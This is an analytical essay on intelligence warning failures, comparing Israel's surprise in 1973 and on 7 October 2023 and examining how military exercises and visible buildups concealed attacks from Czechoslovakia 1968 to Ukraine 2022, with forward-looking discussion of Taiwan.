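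The first assumption was initially well founded. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and its aircraft had bombed targets deep inside Egypt in 1970. According to *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023), the idea that Egypt would wait for better weapons came from Egyptian documents and discussions supplied by Ashraf Marwan, a Mossad spy and the son-in-law of the late president Nasser. Events also seemed to confirm the idea when Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, announced that 1971 would be the "year of decision" and then let it pass without a war.

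In the autumn of 1972 Sadat changed the plan. His army would cross the Suez Canal with the weapons it already had, take a strip of the Sinai Peninsula and hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. He expected the superpowers to step in and force Israel to negotiate. This plan did not require long-range aircraft. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later claimed that he had reported the new strategy, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Zeira's analysts kept checking whether the aircraft had arrived. They were right that none had, but by then they could infer little from this about Sadat's intentions.

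Israeli analysts were less accurate about the missiles. Oren writes that Scuds had been in Egypt since early summer 1973, and that the analysts argued over whether the Egyptians could use them and decided they probably could not yet. So even an analyst who fully accepted the Concept had some reason to worry by that summer.

People often state the Concept more loosely. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes it as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Analysts could at least tell from the exact version what evidence should change their minds. The looser version is harder to disprove because it depends on what counts as winning. The Israelis thought of victory as retaking land by force, whereas Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still get the negotiations he wanted.

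### The alert of May 1973

In the spring of 1973, Marwan and other sources reported that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought an attack unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure, and the army called up some reservists, moved equipment towards the fronts and hurried to form new units. It stood down in August. Published figures for the cost range from about $10 million to $35 million.

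The alert strengthened Zeira's position, because he had predicted no war and none came. But the absence of war was weak evidence for the Concept. Sadat gave conflicting accounts, saying once that he had planned to attack in May and postponed it, and elsewhere that he had only wanted the Israelis to think so. If he did postpone a real attack, Zeira had been right about May for the wrong reason, and the people who had wanted the alert had understood Sadat better than Zeira had. In October, ministers who were asked to call up the reserves remembered that the earlier alert had been expensive and that no attack had followed.

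### The signs of September and October

In the two weeks before the 1973 war, warnings came from a foreign king, the border, intercepted messages and Israel's best spy. Most reached the people in charge, but each had an explanation other than an impending attack.

| Date | What Israel learned | How officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly met the prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her of war | He gave no date, and Syria would not fight without Egypt |
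| September and early October | Syria massed its forces near the Golan Heights | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
| From 1 October | Egypt massed its forces along the Suez Canal | The army was holding an exercise |
| 1 and 3 October | Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov wrote two memoranda arguing that the exercise could be cover for war | His superior thought this contradicted headquarters and did not pass the memoranda on |
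| Night of 4 October | The Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria | Perhaps a quarrel between Moscow and the Arabs, or fear of an Israeli attack |
| Night of 5 October | Marwan told Zamir in London that war would begin the next day | He had warned of war before, and Sadat could still change his mind |

Some of these explanations were sensible. The exercise, Tahrir 41, was on the Egyptian army's schedule. Hussein could not have given a date because, as Oren points out, his source in the Syrian army did not know it, and the Egyptian and Syrian general staffs did not ratify the plan until 3 October.

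Analysts tended to weigh each sign against the original assessment of "low probability", not against one already raised by earlier signs. Suppose they began with a 5 percent chance of war and then saw four independent signs, each three times as likely before a war as in peacetime. Any one sign would raise the chance only to about 14 percent, which an analyst might still call low, but all four together would raise it to about 81 percent. An analyst who explains each sign away and returns to 5 percent will never reach that figure, however many signs he sees. The real signs in 1973 were not fully independent, but dismissing them all still required a separate explanation for each. Egypt had to be exercising, Syria had to be frightened, and the Soviets had to be leaving for some third reason.

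The evacuation of the Soviet families came closest to overturning the belief. Zeira later testified that it had troubled him because he could not explain it. But he kept to his view, and his analysts were still defending it in writing hours before the attack.

Marwan's message led Israeli leaders to start mobilizing the reserves on the morning of 6 October. They also considered striking first but decided against it. Marwan had said the attack would come around sunset, but it came at two in the afternoon, when most of the reserves were still far from the front.

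### The alarm that was switched off

Israel also had a secret system, known as the "special means of collection", that was meant to give warning if the analysts were wrong. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarizes research by Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli historian of the war. He cites a source describing battery-operated devices attached to telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. They could reportedly pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were certain these devices would reveal any Egyptian move towards war.

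A few months before the war, one of the devices fell into Egyptian hands. To protect the rest, officials restricted their use and gave Zeira alone the authority to turn them on. After the Egyptian exercise began on 1 October, several officers begged him to turn them on. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira refused until the morning of the attack, while Dayan and Elazar believed that the devices were on and had picked up nothing. According to other accounts, the devices ran for a few hours some days earlier and picked up nothing unusual. Zeira has denied refusing to use them.

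If Bar-Joseph is right, Dayan and Elazar mistakenly thought the devices were on, which would have made them much more confident than they should have been that war was not coming. Suppose the devices, when on, had a 90 percent chance of picking up something alarming before a war and a 10 percent chance in peacetime. Silence would then cut the odds of war to a ninth of what they were. But a device that is off picks up nothing whether or not war is coming, so its silence should leave the odds unchanged.

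Zeira's reasoning for the refusal was also circular. He told the official inquiry that such sources were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong, but by most accounts he would not risk the devices because he accepted the analysts' view that war was not close.

Historians still disagree about whether Zeira misled his superiors on purpose. Bar-Joseph thinks he may have, and that his reasons will probably never be fully known, although a psychological study points to his low tolerance for ambiguity and his confidence in Israel's strength. An Israeli article, *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that Zeira misled Elazar and others, but argues that Dayan knew the devices were off. In this account, Dayan wanted the Arabs to attack first so that the army could stop them and settle into a new defensive line, and he did not need to know the hour of the attack. That would make the Concept irrelevant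 to Zeira's decision. The article acknowledges that it contradicts the existing literature about what Dayan knew, and it infers much of his motive from his policy. Bar-Joseph's explanation is safer until someone finds direct evidence of what Dayan was told, because it requires only an overconfident intelligence chief.

### Who was to blame

Meir appointed a commission of inquiry in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It put most of the blame on military intelligence and its "persistent adherence" to the Concept. Elazar and Zeira lost their posts. The commission left it to voters to judge elected politicians, although its first report came out three months after the election. Public anger then drove Meir to resign.

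Zeira blamed the Mossad instead. In a 1993 book, he claimed that Marwan had been a double agent who fooled the agency. Most intelligence officers reject this claim, and it fits poorly with the fact that Marwan gave Israel the warning that finally made it mobilize.

Oren makes a better case for spreading the blame. He argues that on 5 October Meir, Dayan and Elazar stopped relying on the assessment that war was unlikely and took seriously the possibility that it was close. They still did not call up the reserves, because they thought the regular army could hold the line alone. Israel had one division in Sinai facing an attacking force of five. On this view, the damaging belief was about how a war would go, and leaders and generals shared it with the analysts. Oren also blames Meir's diplomacy. Sadat had said openly that he would fight if he could not get the Sinai back, and in March 1973 she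 would offer only to move some troops a few dozen kilometres from the canal.

Oren is persuasive about the regular army, since a government with less faith in it would have mobilized on weaker evidence. But he probably understates the analysts' responsibility. Meir called up reserves within hours of Marwan's message, which suggests that a firm warning a few days earlier would have changed her decision. The two beliefs also supported each other. A government that expects to win easily has less reason to prepare for an unlikely war, and can more easily believe that the enemy expects the same outcome.

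### What Israel believed about Hamas

Before October 2023, most Israeli officials believed that Hamas was deterred. They thought its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, cared mainly about governing and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. Their evidence included Hamas's decision to stay out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in 2022 and 2023. The General Staff thought the main danger from Gaza was its roughly 15,000 rockets, and most of the intelligence effort focused on them.

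Hamas was deliberately holding back. Ynet's *בדיעבד, אתה מבין כמה הרגע הזה היה מטורף* (2026), a Hebrew investigation, quotes the minutes of a small secret council that Sinwar had set up, some of which Israeli troops captured during the war. On 8 January 2023 its members agreed to put off small confrontations until the "big project" and to absorb Israeli strikes without responding. Hamas planners had called for a deception plan as early as 2016. They knew Israel listened to their communications and filmed Gaza around the clock, so they accepted that it would see some of the preparations and tried to make Israel misread what it saw.

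Restraint was therefore poor evidence of deterrence. A deterred Hamas would have stayed quiet, and so would one preparing a surprise attack.

### Jericho Wall

Israel had the attack plan itself, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* reports that intelligence about a plan to break through the army's Gaza Division began arriving in 2016 and 2017. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence obtained a fairly general version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. The plan described a much bigger assault than Southern Command, the army headquarters responsible for Gaza, had prepared for. Southern Command's worst case was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points.

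Most senior officers who discussed the document thought it was a guide to the force Hamas wanted to build one day. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and took no further measures. That November, a Southern Command paper of about 60 pages devoted one page to the possibility of a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said nobody told him about the plan until after the attack.

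Some officers who read Hamas's plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. This gap was serious because a plan that Hamas had kept and improved for five years, while training for it, was better evidence of intention than a single ambitious document, which could be a wish list. Sources familiar with the later inquiry thought that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known the plan's age.

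Only two or three relatively junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One was a woman in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, whom the army identifies only as "V." or "Vav". *What Did Bibi Know?* (Segal, 2026) reports that three months before the attack, an army analyst warned that Hamas had spent a full day rehearsing such an assault. Women soldiers at border observation posts had been reporting drills for months. Their superiors had already classed the plan as an aspiration, so they could treat a rehearsal as training without changing their view of Hamas.

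On 14 September 2023, Sinwar dictated a message to Sufian Abu Zaida, a former Palestinian minister, and insisted that it reach Israel word for word. Halabi (2026), in *Sinwar’s note 22 days before Oct. 7 revealed*, reports Abu Zaida's account that Israeli officials questioned him urgently the next morning about the "earthquake" it mentioned. According to i24NEWS's *رسالة السنوار الغامضة قبل 7 أكتوبر*, which cites Israel's Channel 12, the message referred to an earthquake in the prisons over the prisoner issue. Officials connected this to new intelligence that Iran wanted Hamas to handle talks over Elizabeth Tsurkov, an Israeli researcher held captive in Iraq. People at the assessment meeting recalled that the message fitted this intelligence perfectly and that nobody there suggested another meaning.

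It is hard to blame them much, because the message was vague and the Tsurkov explanation was specific and recent. Even now, the reported Israeli view is that Sinwar was looking for concessions and wanted to delay the attack, so the message may never have been a plain announcement of war. The weakness was that they stopped considering other explanations once they found one that worked.

### The last night

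On the night of 6–7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence picked up five signs of unusual activity in Gaza. The military censor allowed fuller details to be published in November 2026. In *October 7*, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) list dozens of SIM cards switched on together, movements by rocket and anti-tank units, and Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, entering an emergency shelter. Ynet's *עכשיו ניתן לפרסם* also reports movements around other senior Hamas figures.

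Officers had two kinds of explanation. One was that Hamas was afraid. The Israeli cabinet had met the week before, and leaks suggested it was considering killing Hamas leaders in Gaza. A frightened Hamas might well hide its commanders and move its rockets. Fear could therefore explain several of the signs at once, which made it a stronger explanation than the separate ones of 1973.

The other explanation was that similar things had happened before without an attack. About 100 Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza around Yom Kippur in 2022, according to Ynet's investigation of the deception plan. This precedent mattered a great deal because fear of assassination explains the cards less well than it explains Deif's shelter, since an Israeli card is most useful to someone who expects to be in Israel.

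A harmless precedent makes a sign weaker but does not cancel it. Suppose the cards had come on together on three harmless nights in the previous year, or under 1 percent of nights. If Hamas would certainly switch them on before an invasion, the sign would be about 120 times as likely on the night of an invasion as on an ordinary night. Even if invasions happened only once in ten years, the chance of one that night would have been about 3 percent. That is far too low to predict war, but high enough to justify waking the soldiers at the border.

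Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes what the army's investigators later found. Israeli intelligence had an indicator model for Gaza with graded levels of alert, and the signs that night did not trigger even the lowest level. This was partly because Unit 8200 had for years concentrated on Hamas's senior leaders and, as a matter of policy, did not actively track lower-ranking commanders. Israel was therefore not listening to most of the people whose behaviour changed most as Hamas briefed dozens of operatives on the Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight.

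Secrecy made matters worse. Intelligence officers were reluctant to tell troops about the signs, because Hamas watched Israeli movements and might work out how Israel had detected them. Several senior officers saw only part of the evidence, and the air force commander received no briefing at all. Halevi and the head of Southern Command spoke during the night and decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, sent a small counterterrorism team trained to stop a raid.

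The border had also been unusually calm. Hamas had organized riots there on Fridays throughout the summer, but on Friday 6 October a duty intelligence officer had nothing to write in his daily report. Some commanders brought their children to the base for the holiday. The next morning, roughly 5,000 attackers crossed into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 252. Of the 671 soldiers, 157 died.

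### The inquiries so far

The army published its main findings in February 2025. Its investigators found "a rigid mindset" on the night before the attack, not negligence, and thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert. They also concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing the intelligence sources. The Shin Bet published a summary of its own inquiry in March. It admitted that it had known of the plan and failed to treat it as a real threat, but also blamed the government's policy of buying quiet in Gaza, which had let Hamas grow stronger.

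In November 2025 a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, found several of the army's investigations inadequate. It also identified signs from the year before the attack that nobody had fully addressed. Hamas had improved its ability to fire heavy rocket barrages, attack observation posts with explosive drones, and breach the border barrier.

Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led a separate inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall. Investigators now think that Hamas came close to launching the plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and that Israel did not notice either time. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* quoted Numa in July 2026 as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He was shocked that some units had expected speech-to-text software to replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. His team's preliminary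 view was that Israel had enough information but misinterpreted it under three successive chiefs of staff.

Segal goes too far in arguing that the problem was never a lack of information. Israel had the plan, but it did not have the minutes of Sinwar's council, and it missed two earlier occasions when Hamas nearly attacked. Either piece of information would have made it much easier for an analyst to argue against the deterrence theory in 2023.

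None of the army's inquiries examined the decisions of political leaders (Benson, 2026, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*). Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister at the time, says his security chiefs wrongly told him Hamas was deterred and kept information from him. But Ynet's *השפעה ישירה על החלטת חמאס* describes a document from his own office, written in reply to a draft by the state comptroller, that lists the instructions political leaders had given on Gaza in recent years. These included postponing confrontations, relying on the barrier and preserving Hamas as a restrained governing authority. The Shin Bet had also warned Netanyahu in July 2023 that Hamas was growing stronger, and had recommended more targeted killings and Israeli-initiated rounds of fighting.

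As with Meir, the analysts' belief and the leaders' policy supported each other. The belief that Hamas was deterred made leaving it in power tolerable, and the choice to leave it in power gave the government a reason to believe it was deterred. Accounts also differ on whether Netanyahu was warned personally. Haaretz, drawing on a forthcoming book, reported that the president of the United Arab Emirates phoned him about ten days before the attack to warn that Sinwar was preparing something big. Netanyahu's office called this an "absolute lie".

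A state commission could question politicians under oath, but Netanyahu refused to set one up. On 25 November 2026, after an election, the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create one. Arab News' *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* reports that the bill must pass three more readings.

### Two failures compared

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | Egypt would wait for long-range weapons, and Syria would wait for Egypt | Hamas was deterred and wanted an arrangement |
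| Evidence that supported it | Stolen Egyptian documents and threats that came to nothing | Hamas's restraint after 2021 |
| What analysts missed | Sadat's decision to fight a limited war | Hamas's decision to stay quiet until the main attack |
| Explanations for the final signs | An Egyptian exercise and Syrian fear of Israel | Fear of assassination and earlier harmless cases |
| Who disagreed | Several intelligence officers and the head of the Mossad | A few junior analysts and border observers |
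| Safeguard that leaders trusted | The special means and the regular army | The barrier |
| Last warning that led to a general mobilization | Marwan's, several hours before | None |

The biggest difference between the two failures was the amount of dissent within military intelligence. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), Bar-Joseph says that many people there saw the danger in 1973 and Zeira, their chief, ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Milshtein adds that Israeli leaders were urgently discussing war on the eve of the 1973 attack, but in 2023 they were surprised by the attack itself, its size and the enemy who carried it out. A more open-minded chief might have been enough to prevent the surprise in 1973, but would have helped less in 2023, when few people disagreed.

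Acting would also have taken fewer resources in 2023 than in 1973, because it did not require a general call-up of the reserves. A telephone call could have put several hundred soldiers in their positions before dawn. Under the warning threshold, that was worth doing even if the probability of attack was very small.

Israel reformed its intelligence system after 1973. The Agranat Commission wanted to end military intelligence's monopoly on national assessments, so the Mossad and the foreign ministry gained more analysts. Military intelligence created a Review Department, usually called the "Devil's Advocate", to argue against prevailing assessments, and since the 1980s its head has reported directly to the chief of intelligence. Generations of officers learned about the Concept in training. At the fiftieth anniversary of the war, senior defence officials said in speeches that intelligence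 work had fundamentally changed.

More assessments help only if their errors are at least partly independent. If two agencies each miss an attack 30 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 9 percent of attacks, but if they miss for the same reason, such as a shared belief that Hamas is deterred, both will miss 30 percent. In 2023 the Shin Bet and military intelligence shared that belief. Southern Command set up "red teams" to question it in the last weeks before the October 7 attack. At the end of September they reported that Sinwar was behaving pragmatically and did not want escalation, with further conclusions due in November.

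The army's latest response is to rely less on warning. Fabian's *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* describes a meeting of senior officers in October 2026 at which the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave Vav a certificate of appreciation. The army now wants to be ready for a surprise attack on several fronts even if warning fails, to base its plans on what enemies can do rather than what they intend, and to update its scenarios every six months. Several Israeli commanders also concluded after 1973 that the army should focus on capabilities, but Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, warned in 2013 that ignoring intentions would keep Israel constantly on alert.

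## Exercises and routine activity as cover for attack

In early October 1973, Israeli analysts correctly said that the Egyptian army was holding an exercise, but they wrongly assumed that it was not also about to attack.

An exercise gives an attacker an innocent explanation for calling up reservists, bringing supplies forward and moving divisions to a border, all of which he must do before a war. He can also use frequent exercises for conditioning, which means repeating a threatening activity without attacking until observers stop reacting to it.

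### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party and began to allow freer speech and real elections. Soviet leaders feared that his reforms would spread. The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence* describes three exercises that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that included Czechoslovakia, held in and around the country that summer.

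The first exercise, Šumava, rehearsed command and communications on Czechoslovak soil from 20 to 30 June 1968. The CIA (1968) reported that the Warsaw Pact had planned it for the autumn and moved it forward because of the "situation" in Czechoslovakia. Soviet troops stayed after the exercise ended. Czechoslovak officials said on 23 July that 5,000 to 6,000 were still there, and the last left only in early August.

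Also on 23 July, Moscow announced Niemen, an exercise for supply and support services. The Soviet Union recalled reservists, took transport from the civilian economy and mobilized forces from Latvia to Ukraine. A week later it extended the exercise to East Germany and Poland. A supply exercise was good cover because an invasion needs the same trucks and reservists. Hungary prepared its own contingent under the name of another exercise, Zala. The third Pact exercise, Skyshield, was for air defence and ran from 11 to 20 August.

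The exercises explained the troop movements, but not why the date of the Šumava exercise suddenly changed or why the troops stayed after it ended. When most of the troops withdrew, they stopped just outside Czechoslovakia and left their route signs in place. Soviet crews painted white crosses on their vehicles to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. An American satellite photographed the invasion force with these markings, but the film did not reach analysts until after the invasion.

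The CIA's analysts understood the preparations well, and in early August they warned that the Soviet high command had prepared enough to intervene if its political leaders wanted to. But the leaders had not yet decided. They met Dubček and issued a friendly statement, the Soviet press stopped attacking him, and most of the Politburo went on holiday. By the CIA's account, the leaders decided on 18 August, and some 250,000 troops invaded on the night of the 20th. Hours before, the agency's director had told President Johnson that an emergency Politburo meeting probably meant an invasion. Johnson thought the meeting was about the arms talks that Washington and Moscow were due to announce the next day.

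The CIA maintains that it never withdrew its warning. *From Spring Part Two*, an NSA history, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the invasion was an intelligence failure. It cites a scholar who thought the Defense Intelligence Agency would almost certainly have issued a warning if it had already had the system it developed later. By early August, it was possible to warn that the Pact was ready to invade, but nobody could have given a reliable date before 18 August because no decision had been made.

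### Tahrir 41

Egypt had held exercises called Tahrir, or "Liberation", every spring and autumn since 1968. Israel knew the outline of Tahrir 41, which was due to run from 1 to 7 October 1973. Its scenario was for the Egyptian army to cross the Suez Canal and destroy the Israeli outposts on the other side, so boats and bridges near the canal were as consistent with the exercise as with a real attack.

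*From Maneuvers to War* (2018), a study of the Egyptian deception, describes how the army also moved its bridges to the canal. They were difficult to hide because a convoy carrying them needed hundreds of vehicles. Several weeks before the exercise, the army drove them to the canal, hid some of the equipment there and sent the convoys back west. It did this several times in different places until it had everything it needed for the first crossing. To an observer, the convoys arriving and leaving would have looked like practice.

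On 27 September Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists. On 4 October it released many of them and announced that the rest would go home when the exercise ended. The release looked reassuring but did little to weaken the attack, because Egypt's main fighting force consisted of regular soldiers. The army also used open channels to invite soldiers to sign up for a pilgrimage to Mecca, so that Israel would hear. *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, reports that Israeli spies then identified soldiers among the pilgrims. Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptians swimming and fishing in the canal.

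Until the last days before the war, most Egyptian officers believed they were on exercise, so anyone listening to the junior officers would have heard no pretence. Division commanders learned the date of the war on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders on 5 October.

The cover also deceived the Americans. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* reports that the CIA's Middle East expert thought Egypt was holding exercises, as it had in the previous two years. On the canal, Israel had posted second-line reservists, some of whom had brought fishing rods. When the reservists saw the buildup, headquarters assured them it was a field exercise, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse*. But aerial photographs developed two days before the war astonished the Israeli command. An exercise did not easily explain the size of the deployment,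 and it could not explain Syria's buildup or the departure of the Soviet families.

Egypt's earlier exercises gave Israeli analysts a series of harmless precedents before the 1973 attack. The Week says that Israel prepared for battle each time Egypt exercised between May and August, and gradually lowered its guard. This probably oversimplifies events, since the main Israeli response was a single long alert. ICGS, an Israeli research centre, thinks that an "exercise routine" eroded Israeli alertness before both the 1973 attack and the 2023 Hamas attack.

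An accurate record of harmless exercises can still mislead observers. Suppose an army exercises twice a year and attacks once in ten years, always under cover of an exercise. Nineteen of its twenty exercises are harmless, but the chance of an attack is 5 percent during any one exercise and practically zero the rest of the time, so observers should worry more when an exercise begins. If a surprise attack would do fifty times as much harm as an alert, the defender should go on alert whenever the chance of attack exceeds 2 percent, which includes all twenty exercises. American forces in South Korea do something similar during North Korea's annual exercises.

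Israel could not mobilize as easily, because most of its soldiers were reservists. The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* notes that calling them up normally took weeks, or days if necessary. Israel's leaders also did not think they needed to pay for repeated alerts. In Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, Bar-Joseph says they were certain they would have at least 48 hours' warning.

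### Russia, 2021–22

Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and called this a readiness test. In April the defence minister ordered them back to their bases. But an army from Siberia left heavy equipment near Voronezh, within easy reach of Ukraine, supposedly for use in Zapad-2021, a large exercise planned for September. Much of the equipment stayed in western Russia after the exercise. This shortened the preparations for an invasion, because soldiers can return by train or aircraft much faster than an army can move its tanks from Siberia.

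In January 2022 Russia began sending troops to Belarus, some of them from its Far East, for an exercise called Union Resolve. Russia said the exercise would be too small to require formal notice under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, but NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the troops would stay. On 24 February they attacked towards Kyiv.

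The Hoover Institution notes that Russia had made its preparations resemble training. The exercise could explain tanks and aircraft in Belarus, but it was a poor explanation for the blood supplies that American officials reported near Ukraine in late January, or for a military bridge that appeared across the Pripyat river, a few miles from the border. In the last days, observers also saw Russian vehicles marked with a large "Z", which served the same purpose as the white crosses of 1968. Even so, Western governments disagreed until the end about whether Russia meant to attack. Many captured Russian soldiers later said they had thought they were on an exercise.

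Earlier exercises had made these signs harder to read. In the summer of 2016, a defence blog post, *Exercises and a lack of confidence building measures* (Corporal Frisk, 2016), described the latest Russian exercises as a mobilization of units that could move quickly into combat. It compared them with the buildups before Russia's attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The comparison was reasonable, but no new invasion followed that year. Russia also often held "snap" exercises at short notice, so observers could learn little from a sudden one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warned that these exercises could hide preparations for an attack on the Baltic states.

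### Telling preparation from practice

The most useful warning signs are things an army needs for war but not for training. An attacker who knows observers are looking for them can hide some of them or do without them.

| Sign of preparation | Why practice does not explain it well | How an attacker can fake or omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Large stocks of live ammunition and bridging equipment near the front | Training uses much less | Bring it forward over several exercises and leave some behind each time |
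| Blood supplies and working field hospitals | Few soldiers are wounded in training | Include a medical drill, or send the blood at the last moment |
| Forces that stay after the end date | Units normally return to their bases | Attack before the end date, or send the men home without their equipment |
| Cancelled leave | Armies can train with some soldiers away | Keep granting leave in units that the attack does not need |
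| An exercise outside the normal schedule | Armies plan large exercises well ahead | Use a regular exercise, or make sudden ones common |
| Identification marks on vehicles | Troops on a joint exercise seldom need to tell friend from enemy | Paint them in the last few hours |

Egypt avoided or disguised several of the signs that an exercise is cover for an attack. It attacked on the sixth day of a seven-day exercise, so an analyst waiting for the exercise to run past its scheduled end would have been too late.

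A bluff is harder to sustain with blood supplies because refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks. But a country can let some blood go to waste to make a threat look real, so stockpiling it does not prove that the country plans to attack.

A reassuring step should lower observers' estimate of the danger only if it makes an attack harder. Egypt's release of reservists did not make an attack harder, and neither did Russia's withdrawal of soldiers without their equipment. If the Russian tanks had gone back to Siberia, an invasion would have required weeks of visible rail traffic, and observers could reasonably have lowered their estimate.

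A halt to routine training, one of Grabo's indicators, is another useful sign. She also thought that a sudden, massive buildup beyond any defensive need made an attack probable. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia fits this rule, but a government that applied it to the Russian buildup of spring 2021 would have expected war that April. Its warnings might then have carried less weight by the following February, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

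### The exercises around Taiwan

American and Taiwanese officials now worry that China could use an exercise to hide an attack on Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. China announced exercises in six zones around the island on 2 August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei. The exercises began two days later and ran three days past their announced end. If Taiwan had treated the extension as proof of an invasion, it would have raised a false alarm.

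Since then China has given less notice. It waited until the morning each exercise began to announce Joint Sword in April 2023 and two more exercises in May and October 2024. During the one-day October exercise, Taiwan counted a record 153 Chinese military aircraft in about 24 hours. In December 2024 Taiwan reported around 90 Chinese navy and coast guard ships in the region, although China had not announced any exercise. China then held Strait Thunder in April 2025 and Justice Mission in December 2025, again announcing each on the day it started.

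Activity between the exercises has increased, though the exercises themselves have not grown steadily longer. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft, fewer than 1,000 times in 2021 and about 3,000 times in 2024. Wellington Koo, Taiwan's defence minister, said in 2024 that the growing scale of Chinese activity made it harder to tell when training might turn into an exercise, or an exercise into a war. In February 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, called the manoeuvres rehearsals and warned that the United States was close to the point where an exercise could hide the start of a real operation.

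John Culver, a former CIA analyst of the Chinese military, argued in 2022 that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be visible many months ahead. China would have to increase its production of missiles, stop discharging soldiers whose service was ending, and pause normal training to repair its equipment. It would also need to build up medical supplies and protect its economy against sanctions. A two-day exercise could not explain most of these steps.

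Culver and the officials are partly talking about different periods. He describes strategic warning of a full invasion, while Koo and Paparo are mainly concerned with tactical warning in the last days or hours. China could spread some of the preparations over several years, as Egypt spread its convoys over several weeks, but landing and supplying a large army across at least 80 miles of sea would still be difficult to disguise.

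His argument is less reassuring about a blockade or a missile strike, which would require far fewer troops and much less preparation. China already puts ships around the island during exercises and warns other traffic away from firing zones. It could turn an exercise into a blockade by keeping the ships there and ordering them to stop merchant vessels.

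## Visible buildups read as bluff in Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022

A government may be sure that the army on its border is not there to train and still not expect an attack, because the army could be there to frighten it. Stalin read the German buildup in 1941 this way. Photographs of an army at a border fit a bluff and an invasion about equally well, because a bluffer wants the tanks to be seen and an invader usually can't hide them.

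Most foreign governments thought Iraq was bluffing in July 1990, before it invaded Kuwait, and many thought the same of Russia in the winter of 2021–22, before it invaded Ukraine.

### Steps a bluffer would not bother with

To tell an attack from a bluff, analysts need to look for something an attacker would do and a bluffer would not. Expense is one guide, because a bluffer will pay for whatever makes his threat believable but has little reason to spend more. Secret preparations are a better guide, because an attacker has to make many of them, while a bluffer cannot frighten the target with preparations it never sees.

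Suppose an analyst thinks a buildup has a 20 percent chance of ending in an attack, and then learns that the country is secretly paying to enlarge its reserves. If countries do this before 60 percent of attacks but during only 10 percent of bluffs, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the chance of an attack rises to 60 percent.

A clever bluffer who believes that foreigners are reading his messages can get around this by letting them intercept a false war plan. He may also send a much larger force than he needs, because a larger force is more frightening.

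A leader may also mean to attack only if the threat fails, so analysts should ask what he will do if the other side refuses his demands.

### Kuwait, July 1990

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt, partly to Kuwait. On 17 July 1990 its president, Saddam Hussein, denounced Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates for their oil policies, and that same day American intelligence received the first unconfirmed reports of troops gathering in southern Iraq. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), a US Air War College paper, quotes a letter published at the time in which Iraq accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaila field on the border and said this amounted to military aggression.

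In August 1989, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had circulated a scenario for an Iraqi invasion, and the US command for the Middle East was rehearsing the defence of the Arabian Peninsula while the Iraqi divisions gathered. But in November 1989 the DIA had judged Iraq unlikely to attack any Arab neighbour, except possibly Syria, in the next three years. The table is based on a DIA chronology posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

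| Date in 1990 | What American analysts saw | What the DIA wrote about Iraq's intentions |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 July | Two divisions moving to the border, then parts of two more, with 305 modern tanks and 198 artillery pieces | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force, but small incursions are possible |
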